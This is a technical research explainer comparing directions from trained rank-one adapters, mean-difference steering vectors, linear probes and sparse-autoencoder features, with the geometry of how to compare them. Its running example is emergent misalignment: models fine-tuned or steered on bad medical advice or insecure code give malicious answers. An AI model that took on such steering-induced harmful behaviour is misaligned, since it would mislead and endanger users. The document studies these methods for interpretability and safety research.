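# Do trained one-direction adapters find the same directions as steering vectors, probes and sparse-autoencoder features?

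## The directions being compared and how similarity is measured

A transformer language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of one), it keeps a running list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers at a given layer form a vector, called the model's activations at that layer. Adding one well-chosen vector to the activations can make the model refuse requests, switch language or give dangerous advice. Researchers call this activation steering, and the added vector a steering vector.

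Some methods train a vector by using gradient descent to adjust a very small add-on to the model, called an adapter, until the model shows the behaviour. Others extract a vector from activations the model already produces, for instance by subtracting the average activation on harmless text from the average on harmful text. Training and extraction mostly find different directions, though they should find the same one if a behaviour corresponds to exactly one direction inside the model. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.05 between adapter and probe directions across eleven tasks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found no cosine larger than 0.04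 between trained and mean-difference vectors that had similar effects on behaviour. The methods optimise different things, so a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that either one went wrong.

### Five directions for one behaviour

This section uses harmful advice as its example behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the wrong answers, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Every method below can use a dataset with this structure, though each uses a different part of it.

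**Output direction of a rank-one adapter.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it. At rank one the correction is the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

Here b is the output direction and a is the input direction. Training uses questions paired with wrong answers and adjusts a and b to make each next token of the wrong answer more probable. It requires no correct answers or labels. Hsu and colleagues trained their adapters on ten such pairs per task.

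**Trained bias vector.** This is a single vector s, added to the activation h at the chosen tokens:

h′ = h + s

Steering vectors can be trained on the same question-and-answer pairs as adapters, with the same loss. Dunefsky and Cohan trained steering vectors on one example each in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*. In a related post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a vector trained to produce a single piece of harmful code also made harmful replies to unrelated open-ended questions more likely. Vectors can also be trained without target answers. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one vector at the end of every layer and trained them all by reinforcement learning, using maths problems and a check on the final answer.

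**Mean-difference vector.** This one takes no gradient descent at all:

v = (average h on harmful answers) − (average h on harmless answers)

Computing a contrastive steering vector requires running at least one pair of wrong and correct answers through the model. The Activation Addition method, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, runs two contrasting prompts and subtracts their activations at one layer. Using more pairs averages out incidental differences in wording. A variant holds the text fixed and changes the model. For bad medical advice, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran identical prompts through a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and its base version, then subtracted the base model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's.

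**Probe direction.** A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from an activation. With logistic regression,

p(harmful | h) = σ(wᵀh + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, c is a constant and the weight vector w is the probe direction. The data are activations with a yes-or-no label on each, which cost less to collect than full target answers. There is a catch when examples are few. Nguyen and colleagues had fewer training examples than dimensions, so their probes separated the training data perfectly at every setting. Many different w can do that, and the penalty on the size of w then decides which one comes out.

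Hsu and colleagues mainly used a more elaborate probe, the Recursive Feature Machine. It fits a flexible non-linear predictor f of the label, takes the gradient gᵢ of f at each of the N examples, and averages the products:

M = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

It then refits f with M as the measure of distance between activations, and repeats. The steering vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction along which small shifts in the activation change the prediction most.

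**Sparse-autoencoder feature.** A sparse autoencoder is a large dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries:

h ≈ c + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Most of the strengths fᵢ(h) are zero for any given token. The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is a constant. Learning the dictionary requires activations from a large body of text, but no labels. Researchers use labels or graders afterwards to pick a feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They kept 1,000 candidates, added each one's direction to the original model, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. One of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning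 therefore influenced which feature they chose but not where that feature points, because the dictionary already existed.

### Why a one-direction adapter acts as a steering vector

Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately, and the last matrix of the MLP writes into the residual stream. Suppose the adapter sits on that matrix, and let x be the matrix's input at some token. Then

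(W + b aᵀ) x = W x + (aᵀx) b

The quantity aᵀx is a single number, so all the adapter does to the residual stream is add b, multiplied by that number:

h′ = h + (aᵀx) b

The push along b is large when x closely matches a, zero when x is perpendicular to a, and reversed when x points the opposite way. The adapter always pushes along the same line. A bias vector is the case in which the multiplier is the same at every token. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one formula, in which LoRA adds a change BAh that depends on the layer's input h, while a steering vector adds a constant change to the layer's bias. Hsu and colleagues make the link exact in their method by appending a constant 1 to the activation before computing the multiplier. If every learned weight except the one on that constant is zero, the method reduces to fixed-strength steering.

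In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters, which can use up to 64 independent directions, on one MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosines between pairs of these 40 vectors were almost always close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay close to a single line, even though the set-up did not require this.

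A fixed vector does not fully substitute for the adapter. When Wang, Engels and colleagues used the average of the added vectors as a constant steering vector, it matched the adapter at early layers on a task about inferring a hidden function, but it varied more and generalised less well. Similarly, in *emergent misalignment on a budget*, steering vectors taken from single-layer adapters only partly reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Sinii and colleagues suspected that adding a constant vector limits performance. On grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their bias vectors reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for rank-four adapters and 86.5% for full fine-tuning. Rank-four adapters also have four directions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of varying the strength, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the bias vectors did better than the adapters. But a comparison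 that uses only b leaves out a, which is half of what the adapter learned.

The identity also holds only for one adapter on one matrix that writes to the residual stream. An adapter on an attention query matrix, for example, changes which tokens the model attends to, and its output vector is not in the residual stream. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) makes the corresponding point about steering: a linear edit to activations just before a matrix equals a low-rank weight change at that location, but this does not make it equivalent to a LoRA adapter trained throughout a non-linear network.

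*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts an adapter spread over many matrices into a single direction at a given layer. The method multiplies the whole adapter by a strength s, takes the derivative of the layer's activation with respect to s at s = 0, and averages this derivative over a dataset. For the single rank-one adapter above, the derivative at each token is (aᵀx) b and the average is b times the mean of aᵀx, so the method returns the output direction, as it should. If there are also adapters in earlier layers, the derivative includes their effects after later layers have transformed them, and the result need not match any one adapter's b.

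### Cosine similarity and the chance level

The standard measure of agreement between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it does not measure how strong either vector's effect is. The sign of a rank-one adapter's direction is arbitrary, because b aᵀ and (−b)(−a)ᵀ are the same matrix. This is a good reason to use the absolute value, as Hsu and colleagues do.

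Two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a small cosine is only meaningful when compared with the chance level. If v lies along the first axis and u is a random vector of length 1, their cosine is u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. When d is large, the cosine's distribution is very nearly normal, and the mean absolute value of a normal distribution centered at 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average size of a chance cosine is therefore about √(2/(πd)).

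With d = 5,120, the width of the residual stream in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.014 and a mean absolute value of about 0.011. A cosine of 0.04 is therefore nearly three standard deviations from zero, and only about one random pair in 240 would have a cosine that large in absolute value. The overlap is still tiny, since the angle is 87.7 degrees and only 0.16% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. A cosine of 0.04 can thus be correctly described as both "above chance" and "almost perpendicular". For averages of absolute cosines over many layers, the chance baseline is 0.011 rather than zero, because absolute values cannot cancel.

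The threshold depends on the model's width. Nguyen and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.020 for their three models and treat any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. That is true at their largest width, 4,096, but at 2,560 a cosine of 0.05 is only about 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

This assumes that random vectors spread evenly over every dimension, but activations do not. If two vectors both lie mostly within the same 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is about 0.1, so a value of 0.15 could easily arise by chance. A stricter control would apply the same extraction method to an unrelated behaviour and measure the resulting cosine.

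Large cosines also need careful interpretation, because two vectors can point in similar directions and still affect the model differently. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared two vectors in Llama-3.1-8B: the activation shift caused by fine-tuning and the one caused by putting eight generic turns of dialogue before the prompt. Their cosines were 0.64 and 0.72 at the two layers reported. The model gave in to misleading cues 87% and 88% of the time when steered with the fine-tuning vector, compared with 53% and 62% with the dialogue vector and 18% without steering. The paper concludes that the cosine alone "tells us little".

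### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A large angle between a trained direction and an extracted one is evidence of a difference between the methods only if the rest of the set-up matches, and it rarely matches completely.

| Vector | Place in the model | Tokens | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Hsu and colleagues | residual stream after each layer | last token of the prompt | 50 to 200 labelled prompts | original |
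| Rank-one adapter, Hsu and colleagues | last MLP matrix of each layer | every token | 10 prompts with target answers | original, frozen |
| Mean difference, Nguyen and colleagues | residual stream, one layer | average over the response | the model's own answers, sorted by a judge | original |
| Trained bias, Wang, Engels and colleagues | MLP output, before a normalisation step | last token, or tokens of a codename | the fine-tuning set of each task | original, frozen |
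| Mean difference, *Many Biases, One Circuit* | residual stream, one early layer | answer position | prompts without a cue | fine-tuned minus base |

The first consideration is which layer each vector comes from. Vectors from different layers have the same number of entries, so their cosine can be computed, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that the additive residual stream makes such comparisons legitimate. But in their results, the vectors that did not align with the others came from very early layers, between the first and the seventh. A low cosine between vectors from different layers may therefore reflect only the difference in depth.

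The point within the layer also matters. In many models the MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream, so b arrives there unchanged. In Gemma 3 a normalisation step first rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor, which changes b's direction. Comparing the raw b with a vector read from the residual stream would therefore understate their agreement.

Mismatches in token position and training data tend to occur together, and the coding task of Hsu and colleagues is a clear example. The probe reads the last token of each prompt, where positive prompts ask for a solution in C++ and negative prompts ask for one in Python. The adapter acts on every token and trains on programming problems paired with C++ solutions, with no language named in the prompt. So the probe direction marks a request for C++, while the adapter's direction has to make the model write C++ without being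 asked. These roles are related but different, which may account for some of the angle between the two directions.

The same method can find different directions when the data changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted misalignment directions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning on several harmful datasets. Directions from advice and general chat data had high cosine similarity with each other, but their similarity with directions from code data was low at all layers and sometimes negative. Removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned, while removing the medical-advice direction made it less so. A researcher who compared an adapter trained on bad medical advice with a mean-difference vector from insecure code could therefore easily attribute to the method a difference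 that came from the data.

Finally, the similarity depends on which model the activations are read from, and subtracting one model's activations from another's can produce agreement by construction. Suppose a single rank-one adapter produces the harmful advice, and a researcher subtracts base activations from fine-tuned activations on the same text, at the point where the adapter writes. Everything upstream is identical, so the difference at each token is exactly (aᵀx) b. Unless those multipliers average to zero, the mean difference must have a cosine of 1 or −1 with b. A contrast between harmful and harmless answers has a milder form of this problem if both sets pass through the fine-tuned model, because the result then includes b times the difference between the two sets' averages of aᵀx. Reading the activations in the base model removes this term, but the base model rarely gives harmful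 advice by itself, so the harmful answers have to come from another source.

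## Why training, contrast and probing can return different vectors

Training, subtraction and probing usually give different vectors, even when the model, layer, tokens and data all match, because they solve different problems. Training depends on how later layers respond to the vector, while subtraction and probing use only the activations.

### What gradient descent follows

Suppose a researcher adds a bias vector s to the activation hₜ at every token t and measures a loss L, the negative log-probability of the target answer. Let gₜ be the gradient of L with respect to hₜ, which lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of hₜ rises. The same s enters at all T tokens, so the chain rule gives

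∂L/∂s = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

Training starts at s = 0. With learning rate η, the first step of gradient descent is therefore

s₁ = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

This vector is the negative of the summed gradient. Anyone can compute it without training and compare it with, for example, a refusal direction. The activations determine where the gradients are evaluated but do not otherwise enter the formula.

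The gradients depend on everything above the layer. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the output logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) change with hₜ. Then gₜ = Jₜᵀ r, where r is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. So gₜ is a weighted sum of the rows of Jₜ, and it has no component along a direction in hₜ that doesn't affect the logits.

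A rank-one adapter adds (aᵀxₜ) b instead of s, and its two gradients are

∂L/∂b = (aᵀx₁) g₁ + … + (aᵀx_T) g_T

∂L/∂a = (bᵀg₁) x₁ + … + (bᵀg_T) x_T

Each token's gradient is now weighted by how well the token's input matches a. LoRA training normally starts with b at zero and a at random values, so the first step changes only b, moving it along a randomly weighted sum of the token gradients. If the inputs share a large common component, the weights are nearly equal and b starts out almost parallel to the bias vector, up to sign. If they don't, some tokens get negative weights and b can start in a quite different direction. As b grows, a turns towards the inputs of tokens where a push along b lowers the loss, and those tokens then dominate later updates to b.

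Only the first step is this simple, because each step changes the activations and therefore the gradients. The optimiser also affects the direction. Most researchers train with Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first step keeps little more than the coordinates' signs. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the vector of their signs has a cosine of √(2/π), or 0.80, with the gradient. With the same data and loss, the first steps of Adam and plain gradient descent could therefore point 37 degrees apart.

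### What a mean difference and a probe record

The mean difference is δ = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations on harmful and harmless answers. Computing δ doesn't involve a loss or any later layers. If the harmful answers happen to be shorter or mention more drugs, δ will include that difference, whether or not it affects what the model writes next. Replacing all the later layers would leave δ unchanged on the same text, but could completely change the trained vector.

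The same goes for a probe, but a probe also takes account of how much activations vary within each class. Suppose both classes are normally distributed around their own means with a shared covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariances between coordinates. (Σ stands for this matrix from here on, not for a sum.) The log-odds that an activation h belongs to the harmful class are then, for equally common classes,

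−½ (h − μ₊)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₊) + ½ (h − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₋)

When the brackets are multiplied out, the two terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel, because the classes share Σ. What remains is

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

Logistic regression has exactly this form, so with enough data its weight vector approaches

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

The best probe is the mean difference δ multiplied by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹. This multiplication shrinks the components of δ along directions in which activations vary a lot and magnifies those along directions in which they vary little. The probe is parallel to δ only if Σδ is also parallel to δ, for example when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

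*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in neuroscience. It calls a classifier's weights a filter and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. In its simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1, even though the second sensor contains no brain signal. Multiplying a single filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern, and for the probe above this gives δ.

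They also measured how misleading filters can be in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a strong distractor and a weak signal. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern, while patterns computed from the filters reached 0.96 to 0.99. The filters also varied much more than the patterns between datasets, each of which had its own noise covariance. A probe direction can therefore move when only the irrelevant variation in the text changes.

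The penalty that researchers put on a probe's weights pulls the probe in a known direction. For the least-squares version, Haufe and colleagues give

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and w turns towards δ. Stopping early does something similar: starting from zero with balanced classes, the first gradient step of logistic regression points exactly along δ. So a heavily penalised or briefly trained probe is close to being a mean difference, and a report of its cosine with some other vector should state the penalty.

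### A worked example with two coordinates

Take a model whose activations have two coordinates, with

δ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = diag(4, 0.05)

The classes differ more along coordinate 1, but coordinate 1 is also very noisy. Its standard deviation is 2, so the class averages lie one standard deviation apart. Coordinate 2 has a standard deviation of 0.22 and separates the averages by 2.2 standard deviations. The best probe is

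w = (2/4, 0.5/0.05) = (0.5, 10)

It points almost entirely along coordinate 2 and classifies 89% of activations correctly. Projecting onto δ instead would classify 70% correctly.

Now suppose the output depends only on coordinate 2. Every gradient is then a multiple of (0, 1), and so is the trained vector. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.5/√4.25 = 0.24, and its cosine with the probe is 10/√100.25 = 0.999. The cosine between the mean difference and the probe is 0.29.

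The probe predicts the trained vector better than the contrast vector does here because the output depends on coordinate 2, which the activations don't determine. If the output depended on coordinate 1 instead, the trained vector would be a multiple of (1, 0), and the contrast vector would be the better predictor.

| Output depends on | Mean difference and trained | Probe and trained | Mean difference and probe |
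|---|---|---|---|
| coordinate 2 only | 0.24 | 0.999 | 0.29 |
| both equally | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| coordinate 1 only | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The penalty λ also affects the probe's direction. The probe's cosine with the mean difference rises from 0.29 to 0.81 at λ = 1 and 0.996 at λ = 10. Its cosine with a vector trained on coordinate 2 falls from 0.999 to 0.77 at λ = 1 and 0.33 at λ = 10.

A trained vector matches the best probe when later layers weight the components of an activation as a good classifier would. This is a reasonable guess for a property the model was trained to detect and act on, but a much weaker one for a label that a researcher made up, since training may never have required the model to separate those two classes. A low cosine between a probe and a trained vector therefore suggests, other things being equal, that the direction that best predicts the behaviour differs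 from the direction that most easily produces it.

The example also shows how two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect. Adding the mean difference δ at full strength raises coordinate 2 by 0.5, which is the whole gap between the class averages on that coordinate. Adding the trained direction at length 0.5 changes the output in exactly the same way. δ also moves coordinate 1 by 2, but in the first row of the table no later layer depends on coordinate 1.

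### Vectors that write and vectors that read

If someone halves coordinate 1 of the same two-coordinate model, multiplies coordinate 2 by 4.47, and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the model computes exactly what it did before. The mean difference becomes (1, 2.24). The probe has to give each activation the same score as before, so its weights scale by the inverse factors, from (0.5, 10) to (1, 2.24). The two vectors, which had a cosine of 0.29 before the rescaling, are now identical.

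Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule for how vectors transform under a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, then a displacement v, which is added to an activation, becomes Av. A probe w reads an activation through the product wᵀh, so to give the same reading it must become A⁻ᵀw, which is w multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Displacements and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers.

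| Vector | What researchers do with it | After h → Ah |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | add it to activations | Av |
| Finished bias vector | add it to activations | As |
| Adapter's output direction | add it to activations | Ab |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature direction | add it to rebuild activations | Ad |
| Probe direction | multiply activations by it | A⁻ᵀw |
| Gradient of the loss | multiply small changes in activations by it | A⁻ᵀg |

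Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert probes into displacements consistently under all such changes, except one that always returns zero. A consistent rule would have to give a displacement that stays unchanged under every matrix that leaves the probe unchanged. These matrices include shears that move every vector lying outside the probe's zero plane, and all invertible transformations of the plane itself, so zero is the only vector they all leave unchanged.

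Comparing a probe with a steering vector requires a metric, which defines length and angle. The ordinary cosine uses the Euclidean metric in whatever coordinates the model has. Yao and colleagues argue that this cosine can be meaningful if we accept that only rotations and uniform scaling leave the representation unchanged. Using the probe's weights directly as a steering vector requires a stronger assumption, because it also fixes an absolute scale.

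Adding v changes the probe's score by wᵀv, which requires no metric and is the same in every coordinate system. In the example, wᵀδ = 6 both before and after the change of units. A researcher who wants to know whether an adapter pushes activations towards what a probe detects could report this change in log-odds next to the cosine.

The table implies that gradient descent depends on the choice of coordinates, because the gradient is a reading vector but gradient descent adds it to activations as if it were a displacement. The first step in the rescaled model, translated back into the old coordinates, is −Σg instead of −g. If there is a single best bias vector and training reaches it, this difference doesn't affect the result. But when many vectors fit the data about equally well, or when training stops early, the result also depends on the coordinates.

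The new units in the example give every coordinate a within-class variance of 1, a rescaling that statisticians call whitening. Whitening always makes the best unpenalised probe parallel to the mean difference. If the output also depends on activations the way that probe does, so that −g is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ, then the first training step is parallel to δ too, and all three vectors have the same direction. Whitening therefore removes differences caused by the spread of the activations but leaves those caused by the later layers. Comparing raw with whitened cosines would help separate the two causes.

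Coordinate systems for the residual stream are not all equivalent, so the ordinary cosine has some meaning there. Most current transformers divide the residual stream by its overall size before each layer uses it. Rotating the coordinates preserves that size, but stretching one of them does not, so the stretched model would no longer compute quite the same function. The cosine means much less inside an attention head, where the model compares a query vector with a key vector. Yao and colleagues show that, at least in ordinary dot-product attention, one can transform all queries by an invertible matrix and undo it in the keys without changing the output. Models that behave identically can therefore have different cosines between queries, or between the output directions of adapters on a query matrix.

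### Which metric to use

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a metric for the model's last step, where a context vector λ meets a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary:

P(word | context) ∝ exp(λᵀγ)

If every γ becomes Aγ and every λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, the products λᵀγ stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine which inner product is right.

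They chose one by an extra requirement: concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, should be perpendicular. They also assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to what they call a causal inner product,

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where the covariance runs over the vocabulary. The requirement still leaves d numbers free, one per dimension, and they set these to 1 without claiming a principle for it. Under this metric the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it become the same. In ordinary coordinates, one multiplies the measuring direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get the steering direction.

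Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using word pairs such as "king" and "queen". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. Adding the converted male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king". This is good evidence that a measuring direction needs to be converted before it is used for steering. But the word vectors act only at the last layer, and Park and colleagues left the intermediate layers, where researchers usually place adapters and steering vectors, to future work.

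A follow-up, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), calls adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". Its alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average word vector that the model predicts, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. The paper proves that this reaches a given probe score with the least possible change in the output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. For a small step, dual steering amounts to adding Cov(γ)⁻¹w, where the covariance now weights each word by its current probability, so the correct conversion from probe to steering vector depends on the context. In Gemma-3-4B, directly adding a probe for third-person verbs gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths, whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

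A small value is harder to interpret after a covariance correction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes near-zero values of the covariance-adjusted product as a sign that two concepts are separable. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same kind of orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. Yao and colleagues note the related argument that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. A whitened cosine therefore needs a control on unrelated concepts as much as an ordinary cosine does.

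The Euclidean metric is also defensible. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that although the loss does not determine the inner product, gradient descent has a bias that can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular in ordinary coordinates. The ordinary cosine also avoids estimating Σ, which has about 13 million distinct entries in a residual stream of width 5,120. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ amplifies the errors in the directions with the least variance. For now, it is probably best to report the ordinary cosine first, with a whitened one beside it where there is enough data to estimate Σ.

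### Different vectors with the same effect

In the first row of the worked example, (2, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) have a cosine of only 0.24 and exactly the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, made this into a general result. For a small steering strength α, the logits are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + α J v

where o₀ is the unsteered output. Suppose some vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, meaning that J v₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = J v, so v and v + v₀ change the logits identically. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well. There are then infinitely many directions with the same effect, and no amount of data on the model's outputs can show which one is "the" direction for a behaviour.

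The proof is correct, but it requires a nonzero v₀ in the null space of J. J has a row for every vocabulary entry and a column for every activation coordinate, so it has far more rows than columns, and its null space need not contain any nonzero vector. The same v₀ must also be in the null space for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

To show that the null space is large, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the singular values of the activation covariance that exceeded 0.01. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They reported that about 94% and 86% of dimensions were inert, but their formula gives about 98.6% and 93.2%. Dividing by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions gives the reported figures.

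The arithmetic slip matters less than the problems with the method. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts cannot produce a covariance matrix of rank above 199, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would show no variance, however the model used them. Directions with low variance can also affect the output. In the worked example, coordinate 2 has an eightieth of the variance of coordinate 1, yet in the first row it is the only coordinate that affects the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated space matches the null space of J.

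Their main experiment tested whether adding a perpendicular vector to a steering vector changes a model's behaviour. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they computed a mean-difference vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered each model with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular unit vector, and automatic classifiers scored the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as equivalent behaviour. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

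A near-zero difference between the effects of v and a perturbed v proves little unless v itself has an effect. If v does not change politeness, the perturbed v may not either, and the two will look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot trait scores for strengths from 0 to 3, but none of their tables gives an effect size for v against the unsteered model on the same scale as the difference. The perturbation may also have been too small to test anything. It has length 1, while v keeps its natural length. If v has length 10, for example, v and the perturbed v have a cosine of 0.995.

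The most striking result comes from Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison of v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. They read this as two nearly opposite vectors with equivalent effects. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could just as well have been 0.54. More importantly, they again report no comparison of the principal component with an unsteered model, and the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment. The result would be remarkable if both vectors did change it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

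The paper reports that v moves the logits by a distance of 44 to 206, depending on the trait and model. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length on top of v moves them by a further 54% to 105% of that distance. A vector in the null space would not move them at all, so these perpendicular vectors are not equivalent to zero at the output. In Qwen, a random perpendicular vector changes the logits about as much as v does.

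Venkatesh and Kurapath reach the opposite conclusion by dividing the shift caused by adding the perpendicular vector to v by the shift caused by replacing v with a random vector. They get ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 and argue that ratios below 1 support equivalence. But replacing v both removes v's effect and adds the random vector's. If those effects are about equally large and perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, with no null space involved. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. For both models and all five traits, combining the other two reported distances by Pythagoras predicts the replacement distance to within 15%.

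Another result counts against equivalence. On the prompts most like the originals, Cohen's d between v and the perturbed v reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifiers, but noisier scores would normally make Cohen's d smaller, because it divides by the standard deviation.

The general conclusion probably still holds, for a simpler reason than a large null space. Researchers usually judge steering by one score, such as how formal an answer is, rather than by the full set of logits. To first order, adding v changes that score on one prompt by mᵀv, where m is the score's gradient with respect to the activation. Vectors that point in different directions have the same first-order effect on the score if they have the same mᵀv. Matching a vector's effect on a hundred prompts imposes at most a hundred such conditions on a vector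 with thousands of coordinates. Two vectors can therefore change formality equally but have different effects on the answer's wording, length or topic, which a formality score does not measure.

This is also a reason to expect trained and extracted vectors to differ even when they work equally well. Every gradient is a combination of rows of J, so a bias vector trained by plain gradient descent from zero has no component along directions that don't affect the later layers' output on any training prompt. A mean difference includes such components whenever the two sets of text differ along those directions. These components lower its cosine with the trained vector without changing its effect, and they could partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues observed near-perpendicular pairs with similar effects. To measure how much they explain, one could compute J on many prompts, remove from the mean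 difference whatever J maps to nearly zero, and measure the cosine again.

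## Rank-one adapters against probe directions on eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues trained one-direction adapters and extracted probe directions for the same eleven tasks in four models: Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to test a new steering method, so they report the angles between the directions only in an appendix. The angles would be hard to interpret on their own, but they also measured how well each direction steers, how well it detects the behaviour, and what happens when a random direction replaces it.

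### Tasks and methods

In each task, the model should do something that the prompt doesn't ask for and sometimes rules out. In the ornate vocabulary task, the prompt asks for childlike words, but the target answers are full of rare words. In the step-by-step maths task, the prompt asks for only the final answer. Other tasks include writing C++, translating a quotation into Chinese and French, rewriting a bad film review as a good one, and refusing toxic requests. Hsu and colleagues steered the model towards one task at a time and scored 50 test answers with either GPT-5 mini or an exact-match check.

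The probe data for most tasks are the same prompts in two versions, only one of which asks for the behaviour. After each transformer block (one layer of attention plus its MLP), a Recursive Feature Machine learns to tell the versions apart from the last token's activation. Its prediction for an activation h is a weighted sum of similarities to the training activations hᵢ:

f(h) = Σ βᵢ exp(−γ ‖h − hᵢ‖_M), where ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv)

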